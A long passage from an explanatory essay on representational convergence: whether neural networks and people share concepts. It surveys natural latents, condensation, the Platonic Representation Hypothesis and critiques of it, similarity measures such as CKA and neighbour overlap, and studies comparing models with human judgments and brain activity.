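When two of these networks give exactly the same probabilities, mathematicians already had a strong result. Provided that the vectors vary in every available direction, which researchers call the diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix **A** such that

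f(x) = **A** f′(x)

where f′ belongs to the other network. One network's representation is then just a rotated, stretched or skewed version of the other's. This is far more useful than a translation that exists in principle, because an engineer could estimate the matrix from a moderate number of examples.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the result does not hold when the probabilities are merely close. For example, suppose two networks each have ten label vectors evenly spaced around a circle, but in different orders, so that "cat" is next to "dog" in one and next to "lorry" in the other. In each network, the vector for a photograph points almost the same way as the vector for its label. As the label vectors are made longer, both networks assign the correct labels probabilities closer to 1, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. But the photographs' vectors stay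 where they were, and no matrix turns one network's arrangement into the other's.

They found a similar effect in practice when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

Part of the trouble is that the usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one network, given a picture of a cat, assigns "dog" a probability of one in a million and "lorry" one in a billion, while another does the reverse. Their predictions differ by only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, even though they rank the two answers in opposite order. Nielsen and colleagues devised a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which picks up such differences, and proved that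 networks close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar representations.

This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell, because an engineer can still read the label "cat" out of both networks, so that category translates. The arrangement of the categories does not. Given a blurred photograph of a cat, one network might give similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog", while the other gives similar probabilities to "cat" and "lorry". Two agents can therefore have translatable categories and almost identical predictions, and still behave differently when they encounter something unusual.

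Researchers can also try to recover an agent's model from its choices, without looking inside it. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose well across a wide range of changes to their surroundings. Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments, and which one can work depends on a hidden condition. An experimenter gradually raises the probability that the patient has the condition that suits the first treatment, telling the agent the probability each time. If the agent switches to the first treatment at 75%, it must consider the treatments equally good at that point, so it is acting as if the second treatment, where it can work, succeeds three times as often as the first does where it can work (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). By repeating this, an experimenter who knows the agent's goal can reconstruct the causes and effects that its choices depend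 on. But the reconstruction uses the experimenter's variables, and Levine notes that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents that model, or even whether it does.

### Concepts in layers

Everyday concepts come in layers, such as "heron", "egret" and "great egret", and a single latent variable cannot capture them all. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many latent variables, each attached to the particular observations it helps explain. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode a body of information in full. Condensation instead sorts the information so that someone with a narrow question needs only a little of it. *Condensation and Relevance* calls this property "local relevance".

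*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains how to score an arrangement. One picks some of the observations, adds up the information in every latent variable that contributes to them (counting only what each adds to the variables above it), and compares the total with the information in the observations themselves. The total can never be smaller. In a perfect arrangement, the two are equal for every choice of observations. For the three coins, the totals in bits are as follows:

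| Arrangement of latent variables | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S for both observations, A for X₁, B for X₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (S, A) for both observations, B for X₂ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (S, A, B) for both observations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Information in the observations themselves | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement that separates S, A and B is perfect. In the others, someone who asks about X₂ alone also has to look up A, which is irrelevant to X₂.

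If two agents' arrangements are both perfect, their concepts correspond layer by layer. Any latent variable in one arrangement, together with the variables above it, which cover more observations, determines the matching set in the other arrangement, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents carry the same information is the special case with one shared variable at the top. For imperfect arrangements, Eisenstat has a weaker theorem that allows some information to leak from one concept into its neighbours.

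The condition is hard to meet perfectly, because any single observation has to reveal every latent variable that contributes to it. Still, layers of latent variables suit biology. One variable might represent what all great egrets have in common and another what only the American birds share, and two agents could agree about both.

### Who divides up the observations?

Both theories start from a list of separate observations, and the result can depend on how someone draws up the list. Suppose two beads on a wire are either both near the left end or both near the right end, and each jiggles slightly and independently. Which end they are at is very nearly a natural latent, since either bead's position reveals it and nothing else connects the beads. But one could also describe the beads by their midpoint and the gap between them. If the jiggling follows the same bell curve for both beads, the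 midpoint and the gap are independent. The gap reveals nothing about which end the beads are at, so the only natural latent left is a constant.

A defender can answer that the beads are the right parts because physics is local. Each bead is in one place, where it can affect a nearby sensor, whereas the gap between them is not in any one place. This seems right for agents with cameras and hands. But physicists often find it easiest to describe moving bodies by their centre of mass and the distances between them, so describing each body by its own location is not always most useful. Agents with different senses might not even start from the same observations, since an agent that received only DNA sequences, for example, would have no patches of a photograph to compare.

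### Does even temperature depend on the observer?

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can estimate the temperature from a single small chunk of the gas, as long as the chunk contains a great many molecules. Once they know the temperature, the details of that chunk don't help them predict the details of another chunk some distance away. Temperature is an easier case than trees, so if observers could reasonably disagree about temperature, a guarantee that they would agree about trees would be unlikely.

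One objection starts from entropy. To calculate the entropy of a gas, a physicist divides its possible states into cells and counts the cells. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell, so physicists who choose different sizes get different entropies. Physicists define temperature by how entropy changes with energy. However, for a simple gas with a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. The rate of change stays the same, so the physicists agree about the temperature.

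Another objection is that temperature is not one thing at the microscopic level, but the theorem does not need it to be. In a simple gas, temperature reflects how fast the molecules are moving, while the light inside a hot oven has a temperature but no molecules. Once the air and light in the oven reach equilibrium, someone could estimate the same temperature from either, which is the sort of redundancy that a natural latent requires.

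The size of the chunks matters more. In a simple gas, estimating the temperature from the energy of N molecules gives a typical fractional error of √(2/(3N)). This is less than 0.1% for a million molecules, but about 80% for a single molecule. Temperature is therefore a natural latent between large chunks of gas but not between individual molecules. Time also matters, because a room where someone has just switched on a heater has no single temperature yet. People and their thermometers are large and slow compared with molecules, so people nearly always observe air at a scale where the concept of temperature applies. An agent that only briefly observed scattered individual molecules could agree with a physicist about every molecule it saw, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it to have the concept of temperature.

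## Are neural networks converging on one representation?

The theorems on translation, including the one about natural latents, apply under conditions that real networks seldom meet exactly. Researchers can instead measure how similarly existing networks represent the same things. If networks with different designs and training data grow more alike as they improve, something may be pushing capable systems towards one way of describing the world. Researchers call this growth in similarity representational convergence, and they disagree about how much of it there is, partly because they measure it differently.

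### How to compare two networks

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking whether the items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. They can't compare the networks number by number, because one might encode a photograph of an egret as 768 numbers and another as 4,096, and the tenth number in one need not represent the same thing as the tenth in the other. To compare an image network with a language model, they use captioned photographs, giving the image network the photographs and the language model the captions.

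Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap considers only the items closest to each item. Let N_A(i) be the k items closest to item i in network A, and N_B(i) the k items closest to it in network B. For n items,

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the items that appear on both lists. A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both networks.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities at once. For each network, one draws up a table of the similarity between every pair of items, measured by multiplying their vectors together (the dot product). One then centres the table, which means shifting its entries so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two centred tables,

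CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. Rotating all of a network's vectors together, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change the score.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that two networks each encode six things by a single number:

| | Egret | Heron | Lorry | Bus | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
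| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each item has the same closest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap at k = 1 is perfect. But network A puts the vehicles between the birds and the fruit, while network B puts the fruit in the middle, and their CKA is only about 0.25.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough network could infer what that world is like from either.

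"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. It also compared image networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image networks' arrangement of the pictures. Networks trained on pictures and captions together matched the language models best, as one would expect.

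The scores were low, however, reaching only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. In a later test with the same 1,024 pictures, one image network and one language model had an overlap of 0.135, meaning that they shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten neighbours (k = 10). That is about fourteen times the score of roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

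"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which rules out many unusual ones.

They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

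log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing both together. If gulls and waves each appear in 1% of moments, and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the network places them close together. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Sentences about gulls and waves will then occur together exactly as often as pictures of them, and a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

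One caption can fit thousands of photographs, and nobody can photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. They found that more detailed captions made the language models' representations more similar to those of the image networks, which suggests that some of the difference comes from what captions leave out.

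### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks usually represent each item with a longer vector, and when the vectors are long compared with the number of items, even unrelated random vectors have a CKA well above zero. Larger networks also have more layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs, so the highest score may be high by chance.

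To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph went with a caption for some other photograph. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. If the observed score were 0.6 and τ were 0.5, for example, the calibrated score would be 0.2.

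Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on k and the number of items but not on the size of the network. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

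### Fifteen million pictures

Two networks may agree on an item's neighbours only because the collection is small. If it contains just two cars, both networks will probably treat them as neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore enlarged the collection from 1,024 captioned pictures to 15 million. The overlap between the networks' ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With many cars available, the networks might reasonably select different neighbours. An image network might select a car in the same pose as the original, while a language model selects a caption about the same make.

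The larger collection also made the test much harder. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the overlap stayed about the same. Even the score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, however fine. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models also kept far more of their agreement in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

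To test whether the captions had simply left out too much, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures. Agreement improved until the captions were between 100 and 250 words long, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image networks. They concluded that image and text networks share coarse categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They compared this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, based on warmth for a tick and echoes for a bat.

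In their other figures, the contrast between coarse and fine structure looks less sharp. They ranked pairs of pictures by distance in each network and compared the rankings. Within single categories, agreement between image and text networks was 77–85% as high as agreement between image networks. For the arrangement of the categories, it was about 84% as high (0.79 against 0.94). The fall in overlap as the collection grew supports their conclusion better than these percentages do.

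They also checked whether the trend reported in 2024 had continued. Across 55 language models, including recent ones, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with a closer match to the image network. The trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction. A language model can evidently get much better at science questions without its arrangement of captions becoming more like an image network's arrangement of pictures.

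### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are nearby and ignores exact distances, while CKA depends on the distances among all the items. Gröger and colleagues therefore changed two things at once when they compared the two measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It is based on a minimum spanning tree for each neural network. If the items were towns, this tree would be the shortest set of roads connecting them all. The measure is the share of roads that two networks' trees have in common.

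For the same 204 pairs of networks, this share generally rose with the size of the networks, even after calibration. You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They then required the shared roads to be of similar length as well. After scaling the distances so that the networks were comparable, they gave each shared road a weight of

exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

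where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. At τ = 0.01, less than 6% of the original score remained, and the trend with size flattened. Neighbour overlap weakened in much the same way when they added a similar requirement.

That result comes from an extremely strict test, which makes the disagreement about distances look more severe than it is. At τ = 0.01, a road whose lengths differ by 5% counts for less than a hundredth of a perfect match. The networks kept about 84% of their score at τ = 1 and a little over a third at τ = 0.1. All three results are roughly what one would see if the lengths of shared roads typically differed by about 15%. This estimate ignores the calibration and assumes that small differences are more common than large ones. A 15% difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to swap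 parts between networks, but it would hardly mean that the networks represent the world differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argued that the earlier studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, on the trees and on the neighbours, but agreement on neighbours implies none of the others, as the example with birds, vehicles and fruit shows. The Platonic hypothesis amounts to a claim of the strongest kind, but its main evidence comes from one of the weakest tests.

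They also found that the trees add less information than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always contains the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, so networks that share nearest neighbours also share much of their trees. In the example above, each tree has five roads and the networks share three, all between nearest neighbours. In the real networks that Shi and colleagues measured, about 88% of the shared roads were between nearest neighbours. The networks shared more of the other roads than expected by chance, but it wasn't clear that larger networks shared more of them than smaller ones.

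Koepke and colleagues saw the overlap fall, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of that fall to the finer scale of the comparison. But Shi and colleagues' measurements also show that the size of the fall depends on which networks are compared. Each time they doubled the number of pictures, the overlap between image and text networks typically fell by about a third. Between two image networks it fell by about 14%, and between two copies of the same language model trained from different random starting points it hardly fell. Image and text networks therefore do seem to disagree at a fine scale, even if the choice of k exaggerates the disagreement.

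Their most important result concerns the calibration. The table shows how closely the CKA score tracked language model size in four families of models. A value of 1 means the CKA score always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
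| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in three families and left it almost intact in the fourth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to searching for the best-matching layers. Some layers have a much higher CKA by chance than others. The best real match may come from one layer and the best shuffled match from another, so the correction can subtract one layer's chance score from a different layer's real score. When they compared the middle layers, or the last layers, instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

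This doesn't restore the case for the Platonic hypothesis, because the trends are fragile in other ways. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap, which Gröger and colleagues had found to be robust. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Image and text networks clearly agree on rough neighbourhoods much more than chance would predict, but nobody has shown that they are converging on a single arrangement.

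Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree more about which things are neighbours than about the distances between them. They propose that networks record the same attributes for each thing, such as feathers or wheels, but give those attributes different weights. Herons and egrets share so many attributes that they will be neighbours under most reasonable weightings, although the distance between them will vary. This resembles Blumson's treatment of the ugly duckling, in which the properties stay the same and how alike two birds are depends on the weights.

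### Molecules and mazes

Pictures and captions are an awkward test of convergence, since people usually write captions to match the pictures. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two groups were more similar than those of the best pairs of image and language networks had been, by a measure related to both CKA and neighbour overlap. Models that were better at predicting the energy of a material also had representations more like those of the best-performing model.

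One exception, a model called MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that MACE-OFF works well only for a narrow range of chemistry, because another model in the comparison did much better on a more varied test.

Their results also show that networks can form similar representations because they miss much of the same information. When the researchers gave models trained on materials a set of large, unfamiliar molecules, nearly all did poorly but represented the molecules in almost the same way. On these molecules, models with the same design resembled each other most. On familiar materials, training data mattered more than design. Models with different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design trained on different datasets.

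In AI research, a world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, usually in response to an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models in five simulated environments, with tasks that included navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model had the same kind of predictor but received its view of the environment from a different image network. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the image networks that supplied their input. By the tenth pass, the predictors had often become more alike again, which suggests that learning to predict the same environment had increased their similarity.

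Not all the models converged. Those whose image networks used the transformer, the design behind most current language models, moved towards the reference model that Li and colleagues had chosen, while one with an older type of image network, a ResNet, did not. The ResNet model was much worse at pushing objects, succeeding 26% of the time against 90% for the reference model. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models, even though its representation was the least similar to the reference. So finding the way through a maze evidently doesn't require one particular representation of it.

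### Are they converging on the world or on our records of it?

Even if networks converge, they may be converging on the records people have made of the world. People mostly photograph things that interest them, using cameras designed to record the light that human eyes can see. Their captions mention what other people would want to know. An image network and a language model trained on this material would both learn a lot about dogs, because people photograph dogs and write about them. Networks trained on another species' records might converge just as closely but represent dogs in little detail.

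Huh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they prefer designs that run well on the available hardware. Both habits could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of reality. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement between image and text networks is what overlapping internet data should produce.

Agreement between networks also depends on the amount of data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text networks agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They explain this as noise, since a network that has seen a word only a few times can't represent it accurately. This explanation is compatible with a real structure behind the words, but it also means that networks agree most about the things people have written about most. They are less likely to agree about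 a species that few people have heard of, as the snail darter was before the dam, than about dogs.

The objection applies at least partly to the scientific models, even though nobody writes captions for the forces between atoms. Most of the models that work from atomic positions learned from structures that scientists had chosen, with energies calculated by approximate methods. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data still limits today's materials models. Similarly, programmers wrote the rules of the five environments in which the world models converged.

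Patterns in data that people produced and selected aren't necessarily human inventions. Networks trained on photographs and networks trained on captions may agree about egrets partly because egrets really do have many properties in common, which is also why people have a word for them. But agreement among networks trained on such data is weak evidence of what a network trained on quite different data would learn. A better test would use recordings that people had hardly selected at all, such as continuous sound from the sea floor, and check whether the networks still found the categories that biologists use.

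Training on shared human data helps people who want to state values to an AI system, because it pushes the system to learn human categories whether or not those categories are natural kinds. But this pressure lasts only as long as the system keeps learning from such data. It would be weaker in a system that came to learn mainly from its own experiments or simulations.

### Why a similar map need not show the same kinds

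A further problem is that similar vectors need not stand for the same things, or for anything. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers use the word "representation" for almost any useful internal encoding, while philosophers ask what makes a state of a system about one thing rather than another. The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty for this view. Suppose a state occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. In the second case, the animal seems to have mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and the animal would not be mistaken in either case.

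The similarity measures can't show whether two networks share the category "dog" and make a few errors or share some other category and make none. If both networks confuse dogs with badly lit horses, their representations may match perfectly in either case. With the unfamiliar molecules, models did agree while missing the same information.

One influential answer is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The animal's state is about dogs because it evolved to respond to dogs. Networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well. On his account, what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to find out both how networks arrange their vectors and how they use them.

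*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) gives some evidence of convergence. Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce each word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one network's directions into another's. They fitted this rotation between a model trained only on text and a model that can describe pictures, using 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant". To test it, they rotated the text model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the other model's encoding of a photograph of a dog. That model answered that the picture showed an elephant.

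This is much better evidence of translation than a similarity score, because the rest of the second network treated the borrowed vector as an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers never trained on text, although people had chosen the thousand categories those classifiers learned. Among language models, similarity by this measure rose with size only up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and then levelled off, so the results don't show that networks will keep growing more alike.

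Even a perfect translation of "elephant" would not settle the category's borders. A representation gives the distances between things, but sorting them into kinds also requires deciding how much distance separates one kind from another. Suppose two networks have identical vectors for every great egret, with the American birds 3 units from the Old World birds. The networks' overlap and CKA would both be 1. If one system treats groups more than 2 units apart as separate species and the other requires 4, the first will count two species and the second one. The two committees of ornithologists were in much the same position.

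Conversely, image classifiers in the work by Nielsen and colleagues could arrange their categories differently even when they gave almost the same answers. Similar geometry is therefore not enough for two networks to have the same kinds, and it isn't always necessary.

The measures also provide little evidence about new cases, because they compare networks only on the items researchers already have. On photographs of emeralds taken before 2050, a network that generalises in terms of "grue" could have the same neighbours, trees and distances as one that generalises in terms of "green", and researchers would have no warning that the two will classify later photographs differently.

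## Do AI systems group things as people do?

Different networks could group things in very similar ways and still group them differently from people. Researchers compare AI systems with people directly by giving the systems the tests that psychologists use to study human concepts.

### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a heron, a lorry and a bus, and picks the one least like the others. Picking the heron implies that the lorry and the bus are the most similar pair. Participants don't have to name a category, so the task shows how people group things by default.

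In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models, using 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios, so the researchers used a sample of 4.7 million that 12,340 people had already judged online. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which worked only with text, received each object's name and a short description. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

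The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that could explain the choices. Each object gets a score on every dimension, and two objects count as similar if they score highly on the same ones. About sixty dimensions were enough for people and for each model, and the researchers kept 66. Most were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related".

People and both models shared 38 of these dimensions, counting a correlation above 0.2 as a match. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. People had dimensions for red, black and white that both models lacked, while GPT-3.5 separated wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. A person might pair two objects because both are red, but GPT-3.5 paired objects that give protection.

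GPT-3.5 never received a photograph, so its neglect of colour is unsurprising, but Gemini also neglected colour. Du and colleagues think mentioning a property such as "red" in the instructions can bring a model's choices closer to people's. If so, the models can use the category "red" but don't by default.

The models' broad categories were much like people's. The researchers used the scores to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories. Accuracy was 83% with GPT-3.5's scores, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. Both models are now several generations old. In a small sample of 2,171 trios, the newer GPT-4 still differed noticeably from people.

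### Robins and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models against three classic studies from the 1970s, in which people had rated 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The tests required access to the models' internal vectors, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

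To test the broad categories, the researchers used a standard clustering method to group the items by their vectors, specifying only the number of groups. They scored how well the results matched the human categories, from 0 for the agreement expected by chance to 1 for identical groupings. The models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layers. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

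The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

Comparing only vectors may underestimate what the models know, because their answers can give different results. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found that similarities based on its odd-one-out answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while similarities based on its image vectors correlated at only 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the difference was slight (0.51 against 0.49). A model could therefore answer correctly that a penguin is an unusual bird even if its vectors for "penguin" and "bird" don't show this. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual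 space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of natural objects were and found that the main dimensions behind the answers corresponded closely to those behind human perception.

Shani and colleagues also argued that language models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. They gave each way of grouping items the score

complexity + β × spread

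where a lower score is better and β sets how much the spread matters. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. If sixteen items are in four groups of four, learning the group narrows sixteen possibilities to four, which is 2 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Every model's clusters scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that people tolerate inefficient categories because those categories allow more flexible reasoning.

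The comparison favours the models, though. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so the test measures their spread using a model's vectors, and the clustering method works by making that same spread small. People who group penguins with robins because the birds share ancestry would score worse if a model's vectors put penguins near seals. We would expect human categories to do worse on this test even if they were very efficient for people.

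Human colour words seem to be close to the best possible balance between simplicity and precision. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had language models learn random systems of colour names and pass them on repeatedly, as generations of speakers do. The systems became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range found in human languages, while the other models settled on simpler systems. This gives some support to the idea that models tend to oversimplify, but not to the idea that human categories are inefficient.

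### Lizards among the plants

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that image networks often put lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. People group lizards with other animals, even ones that look quite different.

The researchers collected people's choices of the odd one out in three kinds of picture trio. Some trios had pictures from very different categories, some had pictures from the same category, and others tested where one category ends and another begins. The researchers measured how often a network made the same choice as most people. A network that guessed would do so 33% of the time.

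| Trios | Agreement among people | Networks before extra training | Networks after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Same category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Borders between categories | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

For the extra training, they adjusted one network to imitate human choices about the objects that Du and colleagues used. That network then judged many new trios, and the other networks learned from its judgments, because collecting so many from people would have been too expensive.

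After training on human judgments, the networks matched the majority's choice on the broadest trios more often than people matched one another. This is possible because a network can learn what most people choose without copying any one person's unusual choices. The training also made the networks arrange pictures much more similarly, whereas their earlier, ordinary training on pictures had left them with widely different arrangements.

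The training also made the networks better at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. They made fewer mistakes on a collection of natural photographs that people classify easily but networks often misclassify. So human categories help a machine classify everyday photographs, although people had also chosen the labels in those tests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model than the one Du and colleagues used, did about as well as the better image networks before the extra training, or slightly better, but scored well below the networks that had received it.

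Studies from 2026 also give little reason to expect larger models to match people more closely without such help. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) trained language models on concepts as well as particular words. This brought the models' similarity scores closer to human ratings on nine collections of sentence pairs, but larger models generally did slightly worse than smaller ones. The study took its measurements from each model's final layer, and larger models may store more of the relevant information in earlier layers.

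*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4 gave the most human-like ratings of sentences, including figurative ones. But agreement was substantially lower on how people and models arranged the sentences relative to one another.

### Language models and the brain

Researchers also compare models with people using brain activity. Typically, they scan people reading or listening to a text and give a language model the same text. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's vectors and check how accurate the predictions are. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies comparing brains with language models from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used this method. They concluded that brains and models may share abstract structure.

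The studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. One found that each tenfold increase in model size improved predictions by the same amount. When another compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and equally long vectors, most of the advantage of size disappeared, and sometimes it reversed. A longer vector gives the formula more numbers to work with, which can improve its predictions even if the model has learned nothing relevant. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing networks with each other.

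The match does not require enormous amounts of text. One of the reviewed studies found that 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, brought a model almost to the maximum. The match does not require pictures either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts learned from text alone predicted human judgments and brain activity. Pictures seem to help, though. In one of Du and colleagues' analyses of people looking at photographs, Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well.

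These results support the claim that brain activity and a model's vectors can be translated into each other more strongly than the claim that people and models use the same categories by default. The formula can give a lot of weight to information the model hardly uses. If a model's vectors contained information about colour but colour didn't affect its similarity judgements, researchers could still use the vectors to predict how a brain responds to colour.

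### Chess concepts that people lacked

All these models learned from human data, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its representations. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can develop human categories without learning them from people, although people invented the rules of chess.

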